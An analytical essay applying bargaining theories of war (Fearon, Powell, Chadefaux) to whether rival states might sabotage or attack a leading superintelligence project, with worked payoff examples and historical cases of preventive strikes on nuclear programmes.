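# Shifting power, broken promises and preventive action against a leading AI project

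## The question and the bargaining view of war

Preventive action is sabotage or attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Political scientists have studied it mostly as a cause of war between states. Writers on AI policy have taken it up because a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could give some government a reason to try it. Suppose an American company expects to finish a superintelligent system within months, and the best Chinese developers are a year behind. The company promises, with the US government's endorsement, that everyone, including people in China, will share in its benefits. China's leaders can wait to find out whether the Americans meant it, or they can act while they still have the means, perhaps with a cyberattack on the data centres where the company trains the system.

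Here, the leader is the company or state closest to superintelligence, and a rival is a state, or occasionally a company, that stands to lose power if the leader succeeds. The leader in the example is a company, whereas armies and treaties belong to states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its adversaries, argues that this difference matters less than it seems. Governments can buy AI systems that companies build, and the US government has already awarded AI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It may also form closer ties with such companies in future. Foreign governments may assume a close link whether or not one exists. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as an extension of American state power.

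The danger to Beijing in the example is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can get its way against all others and keep that position. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, liken a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and they think this prospect may lead some leaders to take preventive action. They also propose using the threat of such action as a deterrent, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise expect states to consider both sabotage and armed attack. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, since its holder would have to keep the harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, but they point out that a rival's belief in it could be enough to start a war.

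The likelihood of any of this is disputed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed state over an activity that looks harmless, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

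An inclusive pledge is a leader's promise that its AI will serve the interests or values of all humanity, rivals included. The hope is that if every country will do well whoever finishes first, nobody will need to compromise on safety to win, or bomb a data centre to keep someone else from winning. That hope is reasonable given the content of the promise, but the timing is a weakness because the leader makes the promise while others can still hurt it and has to keep it after they no longer can.

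### Why fighting is a puzzle

The usual framework for thinking about such promises comes from the political scientist James Fearon. His *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that wars recur even though both sides know beforehand that fighting will destroy things they value. They could instead agree in advance on roughly what the war would have settled and divide what it would have destroyed. Political scientists call their failure to do so the inefficiency puzzle.

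A small example, using the payoffs in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), shows how much room for agreement there is. Let a pie of size 1 stand for everything in dispute between two states, A and B. If they fight, A wins the whole pie with probability *p*, B wins it with probability 1 − *p*, and the fighting destroys a fraction *d* of it. War is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B.

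Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the pie. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. A will accept any share above 0.48, and B will accept any share above 0.32, which leaves A less than 0.68. Both sides therefore prefer any deal that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 to fighting, and this interval is called the bargaining range. If they settle on 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B, A is 0.12 better off than it would be by fighting and B is 0.08 better off. The width of the range, 0.20, equals the share of the pie that war would have destroyed.

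A more destructive war therefore widens the range of deals that both sides would accept. If fighting would destroy half the pie, war is worth 0.30 to A and 0.20 to B, so both would accept any deal that gives A between 0.30 and 0.80. A war between nuclear powers over superintelligence could destroy far more than half of what they are contesting, which would make a failure to find a deal even more puzzling.

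Fearon's result assumes that there is some true probability that A would win, even if neither side knows it; that the states do not enjoy gambling for its own sake (Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception); and that they can divide the pie finely. Under those assumptions, several familiar explanations of war are incomplete. Anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could punish an attacker, means that nothing stops a state from using force, but the state still needs a reason to fight when a bargain would avoid the losses of war. Even if each side expects to gain more from war than it loses, that does not explain why they fight, because each could expect to gain more still from some bargain. The common account of preventive war, in which a declining state strikes before its rival overtakes it, is also incomplete. The rising state does not want to be attacked while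 it is weak, so it should offer the declining state enough concessions to prevent an attack, and the account has to explain why it can't.

### How bargains fail anyway

Fearon finds two explanations that hold up: private information and commitment problems.

Private information can prevent a deal when it leads states to disagree about how a war would go. In the example, suppose A still believes it has a 60% chance of winning, but B has a weapon A doesn't know about and puts its own chance at 70%. A will accept no less than 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the pie, and B no less than 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. These shares add up to 1.04, which is more than the whole pie, so there is no bargaining range. If B had put its chance at 60%, the shares would have added up to 0.96, and a deal would still have been possible.

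States that agree on the odds of winning can still misjudge how much the other side minds fighting. Suppose A makes a single demand that B must accept or fight over. A does not know whether war is worth 0.32 to B or, because B cares little about the damage, 0.38. B would accept a demand of 0.62 in either case. It would accept a demand of 0.68 if war is worth 0.32 to it, but would fight if war is worth 0.38, and A would then get only 0.48. A does better on average with the larger demand if it puts the chance that B would fight below 30%. Even a careful negotiator might therefore accept some risk of war in return for better terms.

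Asking B whether it is tough does not settle the matter, because a soft B would also say yes. In July 1914 Russia told German leaders that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but they discounted the warning because Russia would have said the same if it were bluffing. Sometimes the stronger side has reason to hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a better idea of what its reformed army could do, but the Russians would not have believed mere assertions, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it. AI seems likely to make such disagreements worse because, as Rendall and colleagues note, it is harder to count than planes and missiles.

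A commitment problem can start a war even between states that agree about everything. Both prefer some deal to fighting, but they know that one of them will later have reason to break it. Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 60% today to 90% in a few years. War will then be worth 0.72 to A, which is more than the top of today's bargaining range. A will therefore want to reopen any split that lies in the range now, and B has no court to appeal to. Whether B should fight today depends on the size and speed of the power shift and on the losses war would bring.

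An inclusive pledge raises both of the problems Fearon describes. Rivals may not know whether the leader is sincere, which is a problem of information that inspectors, spies or a long record of kept promises might help to solve. There is also a problem of commitment, because the leader may have reason to break its word once nobody can punish it. Rivals could know everything about the leader's present intentions and still not know whether it will have such a reason later. Delaney (2025), in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies both explanations to the run-up to superintelligence and considers the commitment problem more serious.

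Fearon gives little weight to a third explanation, that some prizes cannot be divided. It matters for AI because a decisive strategic advantage, which only one side can have, looks like such a prize. Fearon argues that states can usually add side payments, link one issue to another, or take turns, and that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. Powell goes further and argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem.

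Suppose that A and B cannot divide the prize. War is then a lottery that A wins 60% of the time and that destroys a fifth of the prize. They could instead hold a lottery with the same odds that destroys nothing. That is worth 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B, against 0.48 and 0.32 from war, so both prefer it. But if B loses the draw, it holds nothing and can still get 0.32 in expectation by fighting. If A loses, it can still get 0.48. Each would be tempted to ignore the result, and each can see this in advance. Powell compares the situation to a contract dispute in which arbitration is cheaper than a trial but the loser can go to court anyway. Even when the prize is indivisible, there are deals that both parties prefer to war, but they have no way to bind themselves to one. An inclusive pledge can be read as an offer of this kind, in which one party will hold the advantage and promises the others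 a share of the benefits.

Powell also describes a case that the simple pie leaves out, in which keeping the peace is expensive. If A and B each spend 0.12 of the pie on arms for as long as they face each other, and the winner of a war stops spending, then peace leaves 0.76 to divide while war leaves 0.80, and no division satisfies both. President Eisenhower seems to have worried about something similar in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell treats this as another type of commitment problem, because two states that could trust each other to disarm would not face the choice.

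Fearon concedes that his two explanations do not by themselves predict which disputes will end in war. States nearly always have secrets and nearly always have no one to enforce their agreements, yet most disputes do not lead to war. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis led to war is close to explaining why a coin came up heads. In a race to superintelligence, the theory can therefore identify when a rival would have reason to attack, but not whether it will.

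### Prevention, pre-emption and attack for gain

The reasons for striking first also differ, and people often confuse them. Delaney, for example, writes of "pre-emptive war" to stop another state from reaching superintelligence. Such a war is usually called preventive.

A state acts preventively when it expects to be weaker later and wants to avoid what will follow. In Fearon's example, German leaders before 1914 saw the growth of Russia's army as dangerous. Even without invading Germany, a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, and Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, would have had to put up with it, at some risk to the empire's survival. Russia might have liked to promise moderation in exchange for peace, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was strong, and Fearon thinks it would not have been worth proposing. On this view, the declining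 state fears the peace it will have to accept more than it fears an attack. Fearon adds that German leaders apparently hoped Russia would back down in July 1914, so the fear of decline did not produce the war alone, though it made them much readier to risk one.

A pre-emptive attack responds to a nearer danger, because the attacker believes that the other side is about to strike. Fearon's illustration is a pair of gunslingers with no sheriff to restrain them. Each would rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The advantage of going first drives them to shoot, and the worked example can show how large it has to be. Suppose that striking first adds 15 percentage points to the attacker's chance of winning. Striking first is then worth 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 to A and 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44 to B. The sum is 1.04, which is more than the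 whole pie, so no division can give both sides as much as they expect from striking first. With an advantage of 10 points the sum is 0.96, and both sides would accept a division that gives A between 0.56 and 0.60. Fearon doubts that the extreme case occurs much in practice. Many leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks that such advantages mostly do harm by narrowing the range of divisions both sides would accept, which makes the other problems more likely to cause war.

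An attacker motivated by gain doesn't have to fear its opponent; it wants something and thinks force will get it. The clearest case in Powell's article is Hitler's demand for a free hand in eastern Europe. Through the 1930s Britain and France made larger and larger concessions, partly because they did not know how much would satisfy Germany. A few days before the war began, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East. Better information had brought war closer because Britain now knew more about what Hitler wanted and would rather fight than give it to him.

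All of these motives could appear in a race to superintelligence. If Beijing sabotaged the American company's data centres months before the system was ready, it would be acting preventively. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) see such an incentive for China if the United States were clearly pulling away towards an overwhelming military advantage. If Beijing attacked because it believed, during a crisis, that American AI had located its missile submarines and a strike was hours away, it would be acting pre-emptively. A state that seized chip factories to win the race itself would be acting for gain. An inclusive pledge mainly addresses the preventive motive, because it is a promise about the peace that the leader will impose afterwards. It offers little to a government that expects missiles within hours, and it would not satisfy one that wants the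 advantage for itself.

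## When a rising power's promise cannot be believed

A declining state has no reason to attack if the rising state can give it enough in return for holding back, so the risk of an attack depends largely on how much the rising state can credibly promise. Powell worked out a general answer within the bargaining view of war. Lake and Wan (2025) point out in *Paradigm Shift* that this view has displaced the older theory in widely used textbooks.

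### The most a rising state can offer

Suppose A and B share a new pie of size 1 every year instead of a single pie. Both value a pie next year at 0.9 of a pie today, so the endless series is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 to them now. A has a 30% chance of winning a war today and will have an 80% chance from next year on. The winner gets every pie from then on, but the war destroys a fifth of each one. Fighting today is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4 to A and 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 to B. Fighting next year will be worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4 to A.

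B will hold back only for a deal worth at least 5.6. A can give B all of this year's pie, which is worth 1, and promise it part of the later pies. But by next year A will be able to get 6.4 by fighting, so B won't believe a promise that would leave A with less than 6.4. That leaves B with 10 − 6.4 = 3.6 next year, which is worth 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24 today. A's best credible offer is therefore worth 1 + 3.24 = 4.24, and B attacks because this is less than 5.6.

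In symbols, let *δ* be the value today of a pie next year (0.9 here) and *V* the value of the whole series, which equals 1/(1 − *δ*). Let *a* and *b* be what A and B can get by fighting today, and *a′* what A can get by fighting next year. B attacks if

*b* > 1 + *δ*(*V* − *a′*).

Because 1 + *δV* is simply *V*, this is the same as *b* + *δa′* > *V*. Subtracting *a* + *b* from both sides gives Powell's condition:

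*δa′* − *a* > *V* − (*a* + *b*).

The left side measures how far power shifts towards A in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the amount by which the total to be divided exceeds what the two states could get between them by fighting. Bargaining fails whenever the shift is larger than the surplus. In the example, the shift is 0.9 × 6.4 − 2.4 = 3.36 and the surplus is 10 − 8 = 2, so bargaining fails.

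A promise that nobody believes does not cause a war by itself. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise only to 40%. A will still want to reopen the deal next year, but it could then get only 3.2 by fighting, so its best credible offer today is 1 + 0.9 × 6.8 = 7.12, and B has no reason to attack. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, similarly finds in a model that when one state cannot bind itself to its later terms, the other demands more at the start. War becomes a risk when the rising state doesn't have enough to offer at the start, which Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, describes as a kind of liquidity constraint. An inclusive pledge is very vulnerable to this problem because most of the promised benefits will not exist until after the leader's rivals have had to decide whether to attack.

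### How large a shift brings war

The condition becomes much simpler if the states are very patient. Let A's chance of winning rise once, from *p* to *p* + *Δ*, and let war destroy a share *d* of every pie. By fighting now, B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) of a pie per year. If it waits, A will insist on at least (*p* + *Δ*)(1 − *d*) per year, which leaves B at most 1 − (*p* + *Δ*)(1 − *d*). B could also have the whole pie in the year before the shift, but one good year hardly matters to a very patient state. B therefore attacks if

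(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) > 1 − (*p* + *Δ*)(1 − *d*).

Adding (*p* + *Δ*)(1 − *d*) to both sides makes *p* cancel and leaves (1 + *Δ*)(1 − *d*) > 1, or

*Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

The left side is what B loses by fighting later instead of now, and the right side is what fighting destroys. The two sides are equal when *Δ* = *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 0.25 when *d* = 0.2. A jump of 0.5 then brings war, because if A goes from 30% to 80%, B can get 0.56 a year by attacking and at most 0.36 by waiting. A jump of 0.1 does not bring war, because B can keep up to 0.68 a year by waiting. The threshold rises steeply as war becomes more destructive.

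| Share of every pie that war destroys | Rise in A's chance of winning above which B attacks |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 percentage points |
| 20% | 25 percentage points |
| 30% | 43 percentage points |
| 40% | 67 percentage points |
| 50% or more | No rise is large enough |

The last row holds even if A goes from certain defeat to certain victory. If war destroys half of everything, B can get at most half by attacking today, even if it is sure to win. After the shift, A could also get at most half by fighting, so B can offer A half and keep the rest. On this reasoning, a nuclear war would never be worth starting to prevent a rival's rise.

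That is too reassuring, because the calculation gives B everything that the two states save by not fighting, and nothing guarantees this. After a jump to 80%, B could get only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 a year by fighting. A could therefore leave B anything from 0.16 to 0.36, and even at 0.36 A would do as well as it would in a war. If A will dictate terms after the shift, even the jump from 30% to 40% is dangerous. B would then get 0.48 a year, against 0.56 from attacking now, and at a discount factor of 0.9, giving B the whole of this year's pie would not make up the difference. In that case, a patient enough state would attack over any shift, however destructive the war. The thresholds in the table therefore mark where war becomes unavoidable in the model. Smaller shifts are safe only if the declining state will still have some say over the terms, which it presumably would not have against a leader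 with a decisive strategic advantage.

Less patient states tolerate larger shifts because they put more weight on this year's pie. With *δ* = 0.9 and A starting at 30%, the threshold is about 31 points instead of 25. Debs rewrites Powell's condition to show that, for a given shift and surplus, war is more likely when the rising state starts out weaker. In the example, the threshold is 29 points if A starts at 10% and 33 points if it starts at 50%. Part of the reason is that a weak state is easier to defeat, which makes attacking it early more attractive.

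Powell shows that the same condition covers pre-emptive attacks. A state that negotiates instead of striking first gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. If striking first adds *f* to the attacker's chance of winning, the shift is 2*f*, and patient states fight when 2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*. With *d* = 0.2, they fight when the advantage exceeds 12.5 percentage points. This is why the gunslingers had an acceptable division when the advantage was 10 points but not when it was 15.

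### Why speed matters

Suppose A's chance of winning still rises from 30% to 80%, but in ten yearly steps of 5 points. No single step comes near the threshold. B must also consider the cumulative rise, because by the tenth year A will again be able to get 6.4 by fighting. Discounted over ten years, though, that 6.4 is worth only 2.2 today. What A could get by fighting in either the third or fourth year is worth slightly more today, 2.6, so A can credibly promise to leave B up to 7.4. B would get 5.6 from a war now, so it has no need to start one.

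A could hand over only one pie before a sudden change in its power. When the change is gradual, A can give B most of the pie for several years, while B is still strong enough to make it do so, and B can accept a smaller share later in return.

Whether a ten-year shift is slow enough to avoid war depends on how patient the states are. If they value next year's pie at 0.97 of today's, A's claim in the tenth year is worth as much as 0.47 of every pie from now on. That leaves B at most 0.53 a year, less than the 0.56 it can expect from fighting, so the gradual shift also leads to war. Krainin (2015) shows more generally that slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war. A government that plans for the next half-century may therefore react very differently to the same rival than one that plans for the next election.

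Krainin also finds that a shift may cause war only after some delay, and the example suggests why. Suppose both states know that A's chance of winning a war will jump from 30% to 80% in ten years. B gains nothing by attacking at once, because its odds will be just as good in year nine and the two can share pies undamaged by war until then. It therefore attacks just before the jump. This means a long peace during a rival's rise is weak evidence that the peace will last. The argument holds only if B knows when the jump is coming and can attack just as effectively at the last moment. A rival that doubts either may attack earlier.

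### A war without malice, error or secrecy

In the first example, A and B agree on the odds, the damage and the date of the shift, and A does not plan to destroy B afterwards. A will only ask for as much as its new strength could win, just as B now asks for as much as its current strength could win.

A also loses by the war. It gets 2.4 from fighting today. If the states could fix the division permanently at 30% for A and 70% for B, the deal would be worth 3.0 to A and 7.0 to B, and both would be better off than in a war. A would therefore gladly give up its freedom to renegotiate if it could. A sincere promise today won't be enough, because A will have a reason to break it next year.

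One reason Powell set secrecy aside is that it doesn't explain long wars well. Wars that result from misjudged strength should be short, since fighting soon shows who is stronger. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Powell, following Fearon, argues that after that long the two sides usually know each other's capabilities and resolve quite well, so something else must be preventing a settlement.

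The same problem appears in domestic politics. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a rich elite can mount a coup during an economic crisis. The poor majority would like to prevent the coup by promising low taxes, but everyone knows that taxes will rise again once the crisis ends and the elite can no longer threaten a coup, so the elite seizes power while it can. Some statistical support comes from American state legislatures, where Rui de Figueiredo and Richard Vanden Bergh found that Democrats were more likely to impose rigid procedures on government agencies when they expected to lose control. A party that restricts its successor in this way accepts less efficient government to protect its policies.

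Powell considers the work on legislatures the strongest statistical evidence for the mechanism, but he thinks it is of limited use for understanding war. A change of a few seats can transfer control of a legislature overnight because the rules give the majority great privileges, but it's less clear what would shift military power so abruptly. He concedes that a shift larger than the whole bargaining surplus may seem implausible, and he leaves open how important the mechanism is in practice.

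### How far the assumptions hold

Powell's basic model treats the rise in A's power as something neither state chooses, like a difference in economic growth. Monteiro and Debs challenge this in work that Monteiro summarises in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* They argue that growth seldom shifts power far enough and fast enough to cause a war, and that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments a state has chosen to make. If its rivals can see that choice perfectly, a state that expects them to attack in response will not invest, and peace holds. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, gives the example of Japan and Germany in the 1980s. The United States never treated their rapid growth as a security threat, but it would treat a decision by Iran to build nuclear weapons differently.

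Building superintelligence would also be a choice, so a leader that expected an attack could stop short of it. This makes Debs and Monteiro's argument encouraging for AI, but only to the extent that rivals can tell what the leader is doing, which is a separate difficulty. Powell points out that a declining state could also choose to spend more on arms and offset part of the shift, and that models that take the shift as given leave out this option.

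The model also treats each state as a single actor. Powell shows that a government's fear for its own position can lead to war even if power between the two countries is not shifting. In the earlier example of a single pie, A has a 60% chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the pie. If whichever party governs A takes 90% of what the country gets, the opposition is left with 10%. The governing party has a 50% chance of keeping power in peace and a 90% chance after a victory, so on average it receives 50% of what A gets in peace and 82% of what A gets by winning. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.39 to the party, which would need a peace that gave A 0.79 of the pie to do as well. B will concede no more than 0.68, so the party prefers war, even though the country as a whole would accept anything above 0.48.

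In the model, a war settles the dispute for good, whereas wrecking a data centre would only delay the leader until it rebuilt. The formula for war therefore can't show how large a shift would provoke sabotage, even with a small *d*. With A's jump to 80% due next year, B can keep up to 0.76 of the pie while A stays at 30%, and at most 0.36 afterwards, so postponing the jump by a year is worth up to 0.40 of a pie to B. If B would lose less than that from sabotage, including any retaliation, it may find sabotage worthwhile even where a war would be far too destructive. It would then face the same decision a year later.

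Finally, the model has no outside party that could enforce a deal or help pay for one. In the first example, A's best offer was 5.6 − 4.24 = 1.36 pies short. If A could borrow that amount against its future income and give it to B, there would be no war. *War with Sovereign Debt*, by Krainin, Ramsay and Wang, finds that access to credit makes peace more likely but doesn't rule out preventive war. The risk of default raises the price of a loan, which would be a serious obstacle for a state on its way to a decisive strategic advantage, since its creditors would have no better means of collecting than B has.

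### Bargaining over the shift itself

The strongest objection to Powell's argument is that A could agree to limit its coming strength. Chadefaux (2011) makes this objection in *Bargaining over power*, where states bargain over how to divide a territory, as in the usual model, and also the military resources that determine who would win a war. A state that has given up resources will have less reason to demand more territory in the next round, so its promise becomes believable. Chadefaux proves that these states never fight, no matter how large or fast the shift would otherwise have been.

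The running example shows why A would agree to limits. Suppose they cap its chance of winning at 50% instead of 80%. The rise is now 20 points, below the threshold of 25. A can insist on 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 of the pie each year after the shift, and B can keep up to 0.60, more than the 0.56 it would get from war. A gets less than it would at full strength, but more than the 0.24 it can expect if B attacks. Chadefaux argues that states often accept such limits, for example by reducing their navies or withdrawing troops from a border. He also thinks many such bargains leave no trace, because a state that foresees its rival's reaction never starts to build the weapons.

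The result moves the question from why power shifts cause wars to why states sometimes fail to limit the shifts. One reason Chadefaux gives is that a state can't hand over experience, morale or knowledge. He thinks this is less serious than it looks, because these mostly make material forces more valuable, and a state can reduce its forces. The same argument might apply to AI as long as know-how is of little use without large numbers of chips. It would be weaker if developers learned to do more with fewer chips.

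Some capabilities also cannot be divided. If a state must either keep an existing weapon or surrender it whole, keeping it would leave the other side unsatisfied, but surrendering it may concede too much and put the state itself in danger. Chadefaux's example of a capability that changes the odds in a single step is a first nuclear weapon. If A has not yet acquired the capability, though, it can avoid the difficulty by going without. In the running example it should, because at 30% it can still expect at least the 0.24 a year that war would bring it. But A has to keep choosing to go without. In Chadefaux's model the resources change hands, whereas a developer that has stopped a training run still has the chips and staff to resume it, and proposals to slow AI development have to deal with this.

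A rising state that gives up power to reassure one rival also becomes weaker against others. Chadefaux models a rising state that bargains with a declining neighbour and with a third state. The faster the neighbour declines, the more power the rising state has to give up to reassure it, and the more it then loses to the third state. If that loss is large enough, or if a war with the neighbour would do little damage, the rising state prefers to fight. An American government that held its developers back to reassure China would similarly worry about anyone else who was catching up. Concessions can also put leaders in danger at home. Many right-wing politicians and much of the army in Japan saw the naval limits of 1930 as treason, and the prime minister who had accepted them was the target of an assassination attempt that year. Leaders also cannot guarantee that their successors will keep to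 such a deal.

Bargaining over power is hardest when the thing that gives a state power is also the thing it wants. Territory and wealth are like this, and AI systems that can run an economy and design weapons would be too. Whoever receives a concession becomes stronger and can then ask for more, but Fearon (1996) shows in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* that this does not have to lead to war. In his model, A proposes a new division of territory in each round, and B accepts it or fights. A's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous round. As long as small gains in territory produce only small gains in power, A can always find a demand just modest enough for B to prefer giving in, and B never fights.

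B may still lose everything. In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory. Suppose each state starts with half, B would lose the equivalent of two years' pies by fighting, and *δ* is again 0.9. A first demands 2% of the territory. B accepts, because 2% is not worth a war, and faces the same choice in the next round from a slightly weaker position. After 25 rounds it has nothing left. If territory had no effect on power, A would take 20% at once and then stop. B is therefore right to concede more slowly when concessions weaken it, but A then keeps making demands.

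In other versions of the model, the weaker side does better. Concessions lead to a stable and roughly even division if extra territory adds little to a state's military odds when the two are near equality. If it adds a lot, the state that starts ahead gradually absorbs the other. A rival that gives ground to an AI leader in small steps could therefore end up at the leader's mercy without ever having a good moment to fight. The absence of war in this model does not show that the leader has kept a promise.

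War becomes possible again in the model when a small concession causes a large jump in power, as when the territory includes a river crossing or a mountain pass. B would give up the land if A could credibly promise not to exploit its new position, but A can't. Fearon found that sufficiently patient states would fight over a jump of any size. Powell objects that this result depends on treating the damage from war as a one-time loss, which becomes negligible over an infinite future. If war instead destroys a share of the pie in every period, and the state receiving the land does not also dictate the terms, war requires a jump greater than *d*/(1 − *d*), the same threshold as before.

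Fearon's peaceful result applies to power that one side concedes to the other. It would cover a rival that sold the leader chips or gave it access to data, since the rival could stop at any point. Research in the leader's own laboratories is different because it can shift power without the rival conceding anything.

Even where the result applies, Chadefaux shows that it depends on both states being equally patient. A rising state that cares mostly about the present will not make large concessions now in return for gains later, and a declining state that cares about the future will not accept small ones. Chadefaux suggests that autocracies may be more patient than democracies, which would make a rising democracy and a declining autocracy the most dangerous pair. The United States pulling ahead of China in AI would fit that description, although Chadefaux warns that a government's patience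 is hard to observe.

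## What states have done about rising rivals

If the bargaining account is right, states attack rising rivals mainly when they expect a large and sudden shift in power, when they think an attack would harm them less than the shift would, and when they can't find a deal that would limit the shift. Most of the evidence comes from nuclear programmes, because a first bomb changes military power more abruptly than almost anything else a state can build.

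### The Baruch Plan

The closest historical parallel to an inclusive pledge dates from 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. On 14 June the financier Bernard Baruch, speaking for the US government, told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that his country would give up its monopoly if several conditions were met. An international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium mining. It would license and inspect all other nuclear work and help countries use atomic energy for peaceful purposes. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

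The United States would make its main concessions last. Other countries would first have to admit inspectors and put their mines and plants under the authority. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over the rest of what it knew about making them.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would sign a ban on atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months of its taking effect, and work out controls afterwards. Moscow objected that under Baruch's plan the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were in place, and would have a large say in when that happened. If Washington then changed its mind, the Soviet Union would have given up its own project for nothing. But under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could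 check that the Soviet Union was not building one. In July, while the talks went on, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Historians disagree about whether either government wanted its own proposal to succeed. Dean Acheson, whose State Department committee had prepared an earlier version of the plan, later wrote that Baruch's language on punishment was almost certain to make the Russians refuse. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), doubt that Washington was still seriously seeking agreement. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) puts more weight on Stalin, who had ordered an all-out effort to build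 a bomb in August 1945 and was unlikely to abandon it. Barton Bernstein, in *The Quest for Security* (1974), concluded that neither government would take the risks that the other required. In his view, even a sincere offer would probably have failed, because either sequence would have left one side exposed.

The Soviet Union could not attack American bomb plants in 1946, so the episode shows how such an offer can fail but not what a rival able to attack would have done next. The United States could attack the Soviet Union, and it was about to lose its nuclear monopoly. Some prominent Americans called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, as the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, but no president ordered one.

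### Attacks that governments considered and dropped

President Kennedy took the idea of preventive action more seriously in the case of China. His officials considered sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland and destroying Chinese plants with tactical nuclear weapons. In July 1963 his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting against the Chinese programme, without success. Some officials came to think the shift in power would be small. State Department planners argued that a few Chinese bombs would barely reduce American superiority and that Beijing would be careful with them. The military drawbacks of an attack, on the other hand, looked serious. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb the following month.

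The Soviet Union considered an attack on China in 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border. China had already tested a hydrogen bomb by then, so a strike could only have limited the shift in power, and China might have been able to retaliate. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites. The Americans made it clear that they would not welcome one. The Soviet premier flew to Beijing in September, and border talks began in October. It is still uncertain whether Soviet leaders meant to strike or only wanted to frighten China into negotiating.

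Fuhrmann lists several lesser-known cases. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant. In the 1980s the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved plans to strike Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called off the attack at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks the attack would quite possibly have led to war between the two countries. Indian officials also feared international condemnation.

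States considering an attack often looked for a partner. India wanted to act with Israel, Israel had approached Iran in 1977 about striking Iraq, and Libya asked Iraq and the Soviet Union for help against Dimona in 1981. A weak state may need a partner to reach the target. For a superpower, the rival superpower's consent mattered more than such help, because an attack the rival opposed could grow into a much larger war.

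The North Korean crisis of 1994 ended in a deal rather than an attack. William Perry, then the US defence secretary, later said that the administration had been prepared to risk war to stop the nuclear programme. Under the deal, known as the Agreed Framework, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in the early 2000s, with each side accusing the other of breaking it, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, twelve years after the crisis. It's hard to tell how much of that delay came from the agreement.

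### Attacks that governments made

The best-known attack is Israel's destruction of Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, in June 1981. Prime Minister Menachem Begin feared a very large shift in power. He said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and Israel would have been lost. Attacking carried little risk because Iraq was at war with Iran and could do little to retaliate. Iranian aircraft had bombed the reactor the year before, with little effect. The Israeli raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. Israel had pressed France to stop supplying the project, without success. It also had reason to attack before the reactor began operating, well before Iraq could have had a bomb, because bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

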